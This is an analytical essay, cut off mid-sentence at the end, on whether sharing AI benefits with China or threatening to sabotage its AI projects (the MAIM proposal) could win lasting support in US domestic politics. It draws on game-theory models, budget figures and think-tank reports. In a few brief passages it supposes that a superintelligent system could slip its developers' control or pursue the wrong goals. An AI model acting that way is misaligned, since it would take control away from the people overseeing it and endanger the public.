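# Sharing AI gains with rival states or threatening to sabotage them: which policy can survive domestic politics

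## The two policies and what each requires at home

Researchers have proposed two policies for keeping a race towards very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) from ending in war: sharing the gains from AI with rival states, and threatening to sabotage their AI projects. The debate mostly concerns the United States and China, and most of it deals with whether either policy would work between governments, such as whether Beijing would believe an American promise or whether an American cyberattack could stop a Chinese project. Either policy would also need support at home. Someone has to pay for it, defend it in public and persuade the next government to keep it, and voters, legislators, generals or party colleagues may refuse to support it. The *domestic sustainability* of a policy is its ability to win approval at home and then last through elections, crises and changes of leader.

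### Why a lead in AI could provoke an attack

If AI systems become able to do scientific and military research on their own, the first country to have them might pull so far ahead that no other could catch up. Analysts call such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term for a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. For example, a country whose AI could find and destroy all of its rivals' missile submarines and launchers might dictate terms to them without fearing nuclear retaliation. The permanence of such a lead would be new. States have often lived with richer or better-armed rivals, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a point beyond which the leader could hold its advantage for good, or even widen it.

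A state that expects to fall behind in this way has a reason to attack while it still can. The leading state could promise to behave well, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it had the advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead.

They also give reasons to doubt that it would happen here. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Experts also disagree about whether advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance at all. In Perry World House and RAND's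 *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent.

Leaders could act on the fear even if it turned out to be mistaken. But the disagreement makes either policy harder to defend at home, since leaders must ask the public to accept a loss or a risk because of a danger that specialists still dispute.

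### Sharing the gains

One way to calm a rival is to give it a stake in the leader's success. *Benefit sharing* means giving another state part of the wealth, services or technology that advanced AI produces, without greatly changing the balance of power. The United States might, for example, let Chinese hospitals use an American medical AI system that American engineers monitor and can switch off. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay written from Washington's point of view, sorts the possible benefits into money and resources, access to AI models, help with national security, and "seats at the table" in decisions about how to develop new systems. It also lists ways to limit what the recipient gets. A government could share models one to three generations behind the best, models built for a single purpose, or remote access that it can cut off at any time.

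*Power-sharing* means giving another state capabilities or decision rights that change its power relative to the giver's. Examples include unmonitored use of the best American models and a real vote on whether to deploy them. The boundary with benefit-sharing is blurry, because a payment also strengthens a state if it is large enough and cannot be taken back. The distinction matters because benefits alone may not win many concessions. If Washington offered China benefits to stop its most advanced AI work, Chinese leaders might worry, according to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, that the United States would later break the deal, keep the technology and leave them with little in return.

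Older models, monitoring and an off switch make a transfer easier to defend to Americans but less valuable to China as protection. Critics who look at *relative gains*, meaning what one side gains compared with the other, may object even to a deal that leaves both countries better off. They may also make the *appeasement charge*, that a concession rewards a hostile state and invites further demands. A senator might say, for example, that cheap access to American AI had only taught Beijing to threaten more often.

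An *assurance* is a promise not to harm a rival, or to benefit it, if it shows restraint. It need not involve any transfer. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. Patell and Guest consider assurances that demand more of the United States, such as putting assets in escrow that it would forfeit if it broke its word. They expect some readers to see even reassurance as an undue concession to an adversary.

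### Threatening sabotage

A *sabotage threat* is a declared or implied intention to disable a rival's AI project by cyber, covert or military means if the project crosses some line. For example, a president might announce that the United States will disable any foreign data centre where AI systems design their own successors without human control.

The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* as a way for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening preventive sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They predict that great powers will not let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the rival could use it to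 dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project first, using anything from covert operations that spoil a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) to physical damage to the data centre. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from making the attempt.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that under MAIM, states disrupt a project before it can succeed. The clearest line they draw is at fully autonomous AI research. If China handed the design of its next models to a huge number of AIs, American agencies might begin with a limited cyberattack, warn that worse would follow, and threaten the buildings themselves only if China continued. China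 could do the same to an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss where the lines lie and eventually to inspect each other's data centres, though they say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty.

Critics doubt that such a threat would be credible. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that better security could defeat covert sabotage and cyberattacks, which would leave only missiles. The choice of means also matters at home, because a government can stay silent about a cyberattack but cannot hide a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country, and its own citizens would suffer the retaliation.

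A leader can lose support over a threat in two ways. An *audience cost* is the support a leader loses at home for failing to carry out a public threat or promise. A president who vowed to stop a Chinese project and then let it finish might lose votes at the next election. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) formally models this cost as growing the longer a confrontation lasts. Kertzer and Brutger's *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) separates it from a *belligerence cost*, the support a leader loses for having threatened force in the first place. The president would incur a belligerence cost if voters turned against him or her on the day of the vow, whatever happened next. A threat can also create a *commitment trap* by pushing a leader to use force that he or she would otherwise have avoided.

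### Bargaining at two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes leaders who deal with foreign governments and their own public at once as playing a *two-level game*. A leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table (Level I) and faces legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups at the other (Level II). A concession that makes sense in the foreign negotiations may end the leader's career at home.

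Any bargain struck abroad therefore needs *ratification*, Putnam's term for any process, formal or informal, by which people at home endorse an agreement or put it into effect. The obvious example is the two-thirds vote a treaty needs in the US Senate. Ratification also fails if a government agrees to an austerity programme and the country's labour unions refuse to cooperate. The idea also applies outside democracies. Putnam points out that the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

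A leader's *win-set* is the set of agreements that would pass at home, and two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands war, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each one for domestic reasons. A small win-set can help in bargaining. American officials negotiating over the Panama Canal, for example, could warn that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But a small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, when a leader makes a promise sincerely and then cannot keep it. Leaders sometimes try to widen the win-set with a *side payment*, something they give a domestic group or legislator in return for support.

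In Putnam's main case, the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to free domestic oil prices. Putnam concludes that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted, for domestic reasons, what the other countries were demanding. An American offer to share AI would probably need similar backers at home, such as companies that stood to profit from the sales.

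Domestic politics also affects how the policies work abroad. Chinese leaders weighing an American offer would have to guess whether Congress would still honour it in five years. Patell and Guest similarly argue that assurances may lose their value because the people in government and their aims change. Putnam was writing about agreements, and a president can make a threat without anyone ratifying it first. But a rival has little reason to fear the threat if it believes that the American public would never let the president carry it out.

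### What each policy needs from people at home

The table below sets out roughly what each policy would require in the United States.

| What the government does | Who has to act | When the question comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Pays money to a rival | Congress, which controls spending | Usually every year |
| Allows sales of chips or access to AI models | Officials who grant licences, and the companies that own the technology | With each new licence or generation of technology |
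| Gives an assurance | The president, or two-thirds of the Senate if it is a treaty | At each change of government |
| Announces a sabotage threat | The president | When a rival tests it |
| Carries out sabotage | The president and the military or intelligence agencies | With each attack, and again if the rival retaliates |

Opponents of a transfer have many chances to attack it, including budget debates, licensing decisions and renewals, each of which is visible. A policy of threatening sabotage is much easier to start. Military cyber units already have the job of preparing attacks on a rival's computers, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, so a president could adopt the policy with a speech, or without saying anything in public. The difficulty comes later, if a rival crosses the line that the threat was meant to enforce. The president then has to carry out the threat, abandon it or explain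 why the line was somewhere else, possibly within days.

MAIM also makes some less obvious demands at home. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the scheme includes limiting a country's own AI development as well as its rival's. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. An American government that followed the whole plan would have to restrain its own companies and tell them to leave some of their most valuable buildings exposed to Chinese attack. That would be much harder to do with a speech and would probably take legislation.

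It therefore helps to test each policy in three ways. Can a government adopt it, given who has to agree? Does it last after the leader who chose it has gone and its drawbacks have become familiar? Does it survive a crisis, such as a spying scandal, a military clash or a sudden advance by the rival? A policy can pass one test and fail another. A secret threat is easy to adopt, but nobody learns whether the public will tolerate it until something goes wrong. A programme of payments might narrowly pass Congress, run quietly for years and then collapse within a week of a confrontation over Taiwan.

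Few authors have compared how well the two policies would survive domestic politics. Hendrycks and Khoja address the domestic case for sabotage in part of a sentence, predicting that states will not find it difficult to justify. Patell and Guest warn that sacrifices large enough to make a promise of restraint believable could be politically difficult, but they focus mainly on how to convince an adversary. Most of the evidence therefore comes from analogous cases, including survey experiments on broken threats and promises, American opinion on strikes against Iran, past aid and technology sales to adversaries, and votes on arms-control treaties. These cases are only loosely comparable. Unlike China, Iran could not answer a strike with nuclear weapons, and arms-control treaties mostly dealt with planes and missiles, which inspectors can count far more easily than they can measure progress in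 AI.

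## The case that threats are easier to sustain than payments

The argument that threats would last longer at home than payments rests on four claims. First, voters treat a rival's gain as their own loss. Second, payments are visible, need repeated renewal, and are easy to call appeasement. Third, a threat places little burden on a country until a leader has to carry it out. Fourth, the public will turn against rival superintelligence projects as the danger becomes clearer. Few authors make the whole argument, but several have defended parts of it.

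### Why payments are easy to attack

Suppose the United States gave Chinese hospitals and factories cheap access to American AI models, and China in return stopped short of fully autonomous AI research. Both countries might end up richer and safer. An American voter who cares about relative gains could still dislike the deal, because better Chinese factories compete with American ones and a richer China can buy more missiles. Supporters can't show voters a war that the deal prevented, but an opponent can read out its budget line or export licence in a speech.

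Yearly renewal makes payments even harder to sustain, because losing a single vote ends the programme. If each vote independently had a 90% chance of passing, the programme would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Real votes are not independent, and a programme may become safer as companies and voters come to depend on it. But a spying scandal in any of those years would give opponents a new argument.

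The fullest recent statement of the hostile view is *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026), a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. Dodge and Hochberg oppose arms control and do not discuss payments, but most of their reasons apply to payments too. They argue that China wants an AI agreement because it intends to cheat. They expect American law to make American companies obey the terms, while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies do not. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it caught up. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's open violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments lacked the will to answer, and with Soviet violations of Cold War treaties.

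Their closest parallel to benefit-sharing is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to make nuclear materials and expertise available for peaceful use. In a part of the paper that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, they note that the technology and trained staff occasionally ended up in weapons programmes, and conclude that such schemes spread dangerous technology instead of containing it. Occasional cases are weak support for that conclusion, since they don't show how many of those states would have built weapons anyway. Opponents of sharing can still easily repeat the argument that the United States shared its reactors and some of the recipients worked on bombs.

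Dodge and Hochberg are awkward allies for supporters of MAIM. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent on its own authority, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They also think verification is almost impossible against a hostile state. Their position rules out the restraint and inspections in the MAIM plan. A voter they persuaded would therefore reject both payments to China and much of MAIM, apart from the threat itself.

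### When concessions invite further demands

The appeasement charge rests on the claim that if a state gets something by being dangerous, it learns that being dangerous works, and so does every other state watching. Economists worked out a formal version using a chain store that threatens a price war against any competitor who opens nearby. Price wars lose money, so competitors might expect the chain to give in. But if they suspect that the chain likes price wars, even a chain that hates them has a reason to start one early, because doing so scares off other competitors.

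*Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) adapts this to a powerful state that faces two challengers in turn. Each challenger can pay the state an amount *t* or refuse. If it refuses, the state can accept the refusal or fight, and in a fight each side loses *k*. A strong state recovers *t* by fighting, while a weak state recovers nothing. Only the state knows whether it is strong or weak.

The argument for refusing to appease holds in this version of the model. Suppose *t* is 3 and *k* is 2. A weak state that fights the first challenger loses 2. If the second challenger still thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the state is strong, it pays 3 without a fight, and the weak state gains 1 overall. If the state had given in to the first challenger, it would have revealed its weakness and lost the second payment as well.

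Treisman then changes one assumption, so that fighting uses up soldiers and money. A state that fights the first challenger may then be too weak to stop a second, who attacks because of that weakness. Conceding to one challenger can therefore be the best way to deter the other, and the concession doesn't reveal weakness if even a strong state would have made it. When fighting uses up a lot of resources, or the stakes are either very high or very low, he finds that states appease in every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own). He argues that the British Empire slowed its decline by conceding selectively, while Spain under Philip IV sped up its own by fighting for its reputation regardless of the losses.

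Treisman's argument applies only partly to AI. A war between the United States and China would certainly be costly, but his argument depends on there being several challengers, and the AI race has mainly one. Machiavelli, whom he quotes, advised rulers to buy off an enemy only when they had more than one. The United States also has to deter Russia and North Korea, so a fight over data centres would drain forces it needs elsewhere, but its case for buying off a rival is weaker than that of an empire with revolts on every border. Treisman cites other models in which concessions to a single challenger can still make sense, for example because they give a declining state time to learn whether its rival's aims are limited.

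Treisman also argues that a state should never give in to a challenger that seeks to destroy it in a single round. Giving China the means to a decisive strategic advantage could amount to that, but giving it access to a medical model that American engineers can switch off would not. The appeasement argument is therefore much stronger against power-sharing than against benefit-sharing. It also fits some deals badly, because Treisman defines appeasement as a *unilateral* concession, and paying China to halt a project and checking that it has halted is a trade.

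A senator who wants to block the deal can ignore all of this. DiMuccio (1998) complained in *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations* that most journalists and politicians had ignored serious research on appeasement and relied on the image of Britain's failure in the 1930s. If that is still true, an accusation of appeasement could persuade voters even when it is wrong.

But Britain's experience also counts against the idea that concessions are always harder to sustain at home. According to *When states appease*, a study of the same period, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain faced strong partisan and electoral pressure to spend money on domestic programs while the danger from Germany grew. Appeasement let him seek security without giving up that spending. Voters compare a concession with the alternative, and if the alternative is an expensive arms race, the concession may suit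 a leader politically until it fails.

### Why a threat looks cheap

A threat that works adds almost nothing to what a government already spends on spies and cyber units, whereas a payment costs money even when it works.

Hendrycks and Khoja add two features that should limit the political damage at home, although they defend them mainly as good strategy. First, they think a government need not say exactly where its red lines are. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to find out what would count. A vague line also protects a leader at home, since voters cannot easily accuse a president of breaking a promise whose terms nobody knew. Second, they argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, so a government might never have to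 defend a particular attack in public.

Hendrycks and Khoja's plan to escalate in steps could also make the threat easier to sustain. They think a rival that ignores the early warnings has confirmed its hostile intentions, so a president would ask the public to accept a serious attack only after milder measures had failed. The policy also would not have to last forever. They hope MAIM will hold off dangerous projects "for some years" until governments can reach an agreement they can verify.

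Quiet preparation can still become a public controversy, as the reception of a recent think-tank report shows on a small scale. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security, asks what the United States and China would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, were imminent or had already arrived. He recommends a scenario exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends talks with Beijing about AI, along with steps to keep American technology from aiding China's AI development. Those steps would leave little room for sharing.

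This kind of exercise needs no vote in Congress and doesn't commit the president to anything. The report's executive summary and list of recommendations don't mention military strikes, but Stokes discusses them as an option elsewhere. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that conventional munitions could destroy data centres and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French news article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

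The headlines went further than Stokes did. About two weeks after the report came out, the technology site TechRadar published Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, and attributed those words to Stokes. The Chinese web portal China.com ran *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres".

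A few headlines are weak evidence of what voters think. Still, a president who ordered the exercise could expect similar headlines, and would have to answer for a bombing plan he or she had not adopted. Announcing the threat would presumably bring more such headlines, so voters could punish the president for belligerence long before anyone used force.

### Whether opinion will turn against rival projects

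Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people today see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they think this will change. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930, yet countries came to live by it. They expect norms to shift towards accepting sabotage as self-preservation as national security experts grasp what superintelligence could do. States will then, they argue, not find it difficult to justify to other governments and their own citizens why they disrupted a rival's bid for superintelligence.

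Threats also give leaders an argument they can make to the public. Researchers at RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that sabotage is a proportionate way to keep some balance of power. A president could make much the same argument on television by saying that China is trying to build a machine that would let it rule the United States, and that the government is stopping it. The president could also argue that China might lose control of the machine, and allied governments might repeat that argument.

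Hendrycks and Khoja offer no polling or voting record to support this forecast. The nuclear comparison does not quite fit either, since under MAIM a government would ask its citizens to support striking a country that had not yet attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and polls on the Iran strikes are a better guide to how the public might react.

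Their forecast also moves from experts to voters, but they do not explain how the experts would persuade the voters. Experts may also disagree with each other. Stokes argues in the CNAS report that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, which might prove unworkable. He also finds that AGI is not yet the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. Members of Congress who opposed sabotage could call witnesses to make these points.

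Some evidence suggests that belief in the danger changes what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, but carrying it out would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. That might help in an emergency, but it would leave out many of the people whose support the policy would later need.

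*Superintelligence Strategy*, the original MAIM paper, has three main parts: deterring rivals, using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and military, and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Sharing the gains with rivals and winning consent at home are not among them.

### What changes when leaders answer to voters

Governments may find sabotage tempting even without public support for it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Root (2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. He begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating. Root finds that mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that the equilibrium is for both to sabotage.

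The numbers below illustrate how this works, but they are not Root's. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and only 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, it gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. Sabotage is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

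Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation. Conditions for cooperation begin to appear only when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals.

Root does not list domestic politics among the factors in his summary, but it could change the answer. If backlash at home lowers a president's payoff from sabotage by more than one point in the table, cooperation becomes the better American choice whatever China does. If the appeasement charge instead lowers the payoff from cooperation, sabotage becomes more attractive. The model gives a reason to expect governments to want sabotage, but whether a leader who faces voters wants it too would depend on the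 size of these two effects.

### What the evidence has to decide

The case for threats would be weaker if research showed that voters would accept a Chinese gain as long as it was civilian and Americans gained too. It would also be weaker if Congress kept paying or selling to an adversary through a crisis because companies and districts at home had come to rely on the money, or if leaders lost support simply for making threats, even while the threats were working.

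The claim about future opinion is the hardest to test because no public has yet seen a rival come close to superintelligence. Past preventive strikes are only a partial test of whether people accept force against a future danger.

Much also depends on how often a rival would test the threat. If the chance of a test were 10% each year, the threat would have a 35% chance of going ten years untested, the same as the yearly payment's chance of surviving ten years in the earlier example. The comparison would then depend on the consequences of failure. A failed vote ends a programme and perhaps a deal with China, whereas a failed threat leaves a president to choose between backing down publicly and attacking a nuclear-armed state.

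## The case that sharing and reassurance can be defended at home

Supporters of sharing can point out that a failed payment does far less harm than a failed threat. A president could therefore present payments as spending on Americans' own safety and choose a form of payment that opponents would find hard to attack.

### Paying for security

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds three motives behind calls to share the benefits of AI: helping poorer countries grow faster, helping them develop their own technology, and advancing the foreign policy of the state that shares. Only the third offers much support for payments to China. The report suggests that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might share some benefits with competitors to reassure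 them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. The report adds that such programmes would face greater political and security challenges than other kinds of sharing.

Moral arguments would probably not help much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. But one of their main arguments, which appeals to human rights, applies most strongly to people who lack food, shelter or medicine, and they accept that it seems to stop applying once people have those things. A senator could agree with it and still prefer to send the money to a poor country such as Ethiopia rather than to a rival state.

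The self-interested argument works even for voters who dislike China. Suppose a war would cost the United States $10 trillion. A programme that cost $5 billion a year would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of war by more than 0.05 percentage points.

Supporters still could not prove that the chance of war had fallen, so it would help to get something visible in return. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (August 2024) suggests giving competitors specialised AI systems that are mainly useful for defence. In exchange, the competitors would halt certain high-risk AI development and stop stealing the weights of American models (the numbers that make up a trained model). A president could at least tell voters that the thefts had fallen, if the intelligence agencies agreed. The essay cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent, though that money went to Western Europe, not to a rival.

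Patell and Guest answer the objection that reassuring an adversary concedes too much. They write that restraint benefits the United States, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if America won. In their account, the United States gives up only the option of threatening another state's survival, which they call "trampling". They also point out that at times during the Cold War it arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war.

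This answer works better for promises than for payments, because Americans who never wanted to trample China give up nothing by promising not to, but sending money still costs them. It also doesn't address how much a rival might ask for next. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that states expecting rewards for slowing down may speed up first to get a larger reward, and Patell and Guest list how to keep a rival's demands reasonable as a question for future research.

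### Living under a standing threat

A sabotage threat also has drawbacks for the people it protects. Mazarr argues that there is no obvious point in a rival's progress at which to attack, and that intelligence about that progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each government would therefore watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Because MAIM requires a state to act before its rival finishes, leaders would have to consider an immediate strike whenever a breakthrough was reported.

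Mazarr is writing about governments, but the public would live through the same alarms. A Chinese company might claim that its AI had designed a better successor without human help. Officials would leak their worries, the opposition would ask why the president had done nothing, and stock markets would fall. Six weeks later the claim might turn out to be exaggerated, and the following spring the same thing could happen with a different company. A programme of payments might cause an ugly budget debate every year, but it would not make anyone fear a missile attack.

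The argument has limits. Fear can raise support for a confrontational leader, at least for a while, and people lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades without demanding that their governments give up deterrence. If agencies kept both the threat and the sabotage secret, most voters would not notice them. The argument is strongest against a public threat that the rival tests often.

### Choosing what to share

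Dennis and colleagues divide what a country could share into the resources for building AI (such as chips, data and skilled people), access to finished AI systems, and money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds help with national security and a say in decisions. Voters would see these forms of sharing very differently.

Money is the simplest benefit for the recipient to use, but also the easiest for critics to count. One way around Congress is the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of their profits above some very high threshold. This avoids the need to persuade reluctant legislators, but shareholders would be reluctant too. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and would have passed anything above the cap to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to drop the cap to attract investment.

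Sharing access to AI models might not need any public money. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish benefits that spread passively through markets from those shared deliberately. Dennis and colleagues found in January 2025 that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, so the market route was largely closed there. If the American government encouraged companies to sell monitored access to Chinese hospitals, the hospitals would pay for it and the companies would have a reason to lobby for the policy. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, the seller could limit such sales further by slowing the model down, restricting how many copies run at once, filtering its answers, or renting out chips that can run existing models but not train new ones.

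Decision rights range from harmless to drastic. Chinese scientists might suggest tests for American models to pass, join AI safety research, or vote on whether to release a system. Only the vote would clearly be power-sharing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), co-written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that the security risk of joint safety research varies by area, depending particularly on how far the work could advance dangerous capabilities. Officials could therefore start with the areas easiest to defend.

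The United States already gives rivals some security help, though this may sound like the hardest kind of help to sell to voters. Dennis and colleagues note that it shares space surveillance data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. This also benefits Americans, and few voters have probably heard of it. Helping China improve its missile defences would be harder to defend at home, because it could weaken American nuclear deterrence.

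The table below gives a rough comparison of the four kinds.

| What the United States shares | Visibility at home | How easily Washington could withdraw it | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High, because the sum appears in the budget | It can stop future payments but cannot recover past ones | Taxpayers, and legislators who want the money spent at home |
| Monitored access to AI models | Moderate, because it looks like ordinary trade | Within minutes | Officials and legislators worried about military use, and firms that compete with the Chinese users |
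| Decision rights | Low for advice, very high for a vote | Easily on paper, but only by openly breaking an agreement | AI companies, the military and defenders of national sovereignty |
| Security help | Low for data, high for weapons or defences | Easily for data, hardly at all for equipment and know-how | The military, intelligence agencies and nervous allies |

Monitored access and shared data look like the easiest to sustain, but their low visibility can also hurt them. If a newspaper discovered that a Chinese weapons laboratory had been using a model meant for hospitals, voters who had never heard of the programme might immediately turn against it. Opponents could also raise a strategic objection. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between two countries and so tempts the one behind to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

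### How large a payment might be

Suppose the United States offered China 1% of its gross domestic product (GDP) each year. US GDP was running at about $32 trillion a year at the end of 2025 and has grown since. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), a US Bureau of Economic Analysis release, gives a growth rate of 6.2% a year before adjusting for inflation. The offer would therefore be worth at least $320 billion a year.

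Congress spends far less than that on the rest of the world. The bill that funds American diplomacy and foreign aid totals $50.0 billion for fiscal year 2026, 16% less than the year before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026*. Figures from the Congressional Research Service imply that about $35 billion of this went to the accounts that pay for most foreign assistance.

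| | Amount | How many times larger 1% of GDP would be |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of US GDP | $320 billion | – |
| Diplomacy and foreign aid together, fiscal 2026 | $50 billion | 6.4 |
| Foreign assistance accounts alone, fiscal 2026 | $35 billion | 9.1 |

The payment would cost about $940 per American but come to only about $230 per person in China, so Chinese leaders might not think it worth as much as a major AI project.

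The budget is also shrinking. Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 8595, FY27 National Security-State Funds* (2026) calculates that the House of Representatives' bill for fiscal 2027 would cut the total by another 6% and contributions to multilateral aid by 52%. Legislators defend much of the remaining aid as a way to oppose China. The Senate committee's summary lists $1.8 billion for countering China first among its main points, and the House Appropriations Committee promoted the 2027 bill in similar terms when the House passed it. A 1% payment would give China nearly 180 times the amount that the Senate committee highlighted for countering it.

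Americans are not unusually stingy with foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, and that this aid was mostly for poor countries, not for rivals.

Supporters could reply that AI would make the payment affordable. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, $320 billion would be 0.1% of GDP, about the share that foreign assistance accounts take today. Legislators might also find it easier to give away part of a windfall than taxes that voters already pay. But the offer may have to come before the windfall, while the rival is still deciding whether to attack.

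### Why benefits that are easy to approve reassure less

Being able to switch off China's access to American models at any time would help reassure a worried senator, but it would also give Chinese leaders more reason to doubt that the deal will last, because a later president could end it more easily. Suppose Chinese leaders value the AI project they would give up at 100, and access to American models at 20 a year. If they think there is a 10% chance each year that Washington will cut them off, they can expect about ten years of access, worth 200, and the deal is attractive. If they think the chance is one in three, they can expect about three years, worth 60, and they should refuse. The deal stops being worthwhile once the yearly chance reaches 20%.

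The recipient may worry more about being coerced than about losing the benefit. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country can come to depend on foreign AI for economic growth and public services, and that the provider can then demand policy changes by threatening to cut off access. They have poorer countries in mind, but Chinese leaders could see the same danger in letting American models into their hospitals.

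A gift that the United States cannot take back avoids this problem, but it is a *sunk cost*, meaning one that a state pays whatever it does later. Patell and Guest explain that sunk costs are poor signals of restraint. An America that planned to dominate everyone would also be happy to make the gift, because it would keep China quiet until it was too late to stop the plan. Once the money was gone, the gift would give the United States no further reason to keep its word. A large enough gift would strengthen China whatever American leaders intended, but that would be closer to power-sharing, which is harder to defend at home.

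*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests moving in small, reversible steps. For example, China might halt a project without dismantling it, and restart it if the United States broke the agreement. This should help in Congress, since members could see what China had done before they approved the next payment. Neither side would lose much if the other cheated, but either could also leave easily in a crisis.

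### Putting the money in escrow

Patell and Guest propose an escrow in which a third party would hold American money or computing equipment, and the United States would lose it if it used AI to trample another country. This would be easier to explain to voters than a gift, because the United States would lose nothing in the end if it kept its word.

One difficulty is deciding when to return the assets, because if the date were fixed, the United States could wait until the day after to attack. Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, so the arrangement could last indefinitely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Another option is to return the assets a set time after American AI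 reaches some level of ability, which would give rivals a safe period to negotiate or catch up.

The amount is a harder problem. In Patell and Guest's simplest model, a state that wants to dominate others keeps its promise only if

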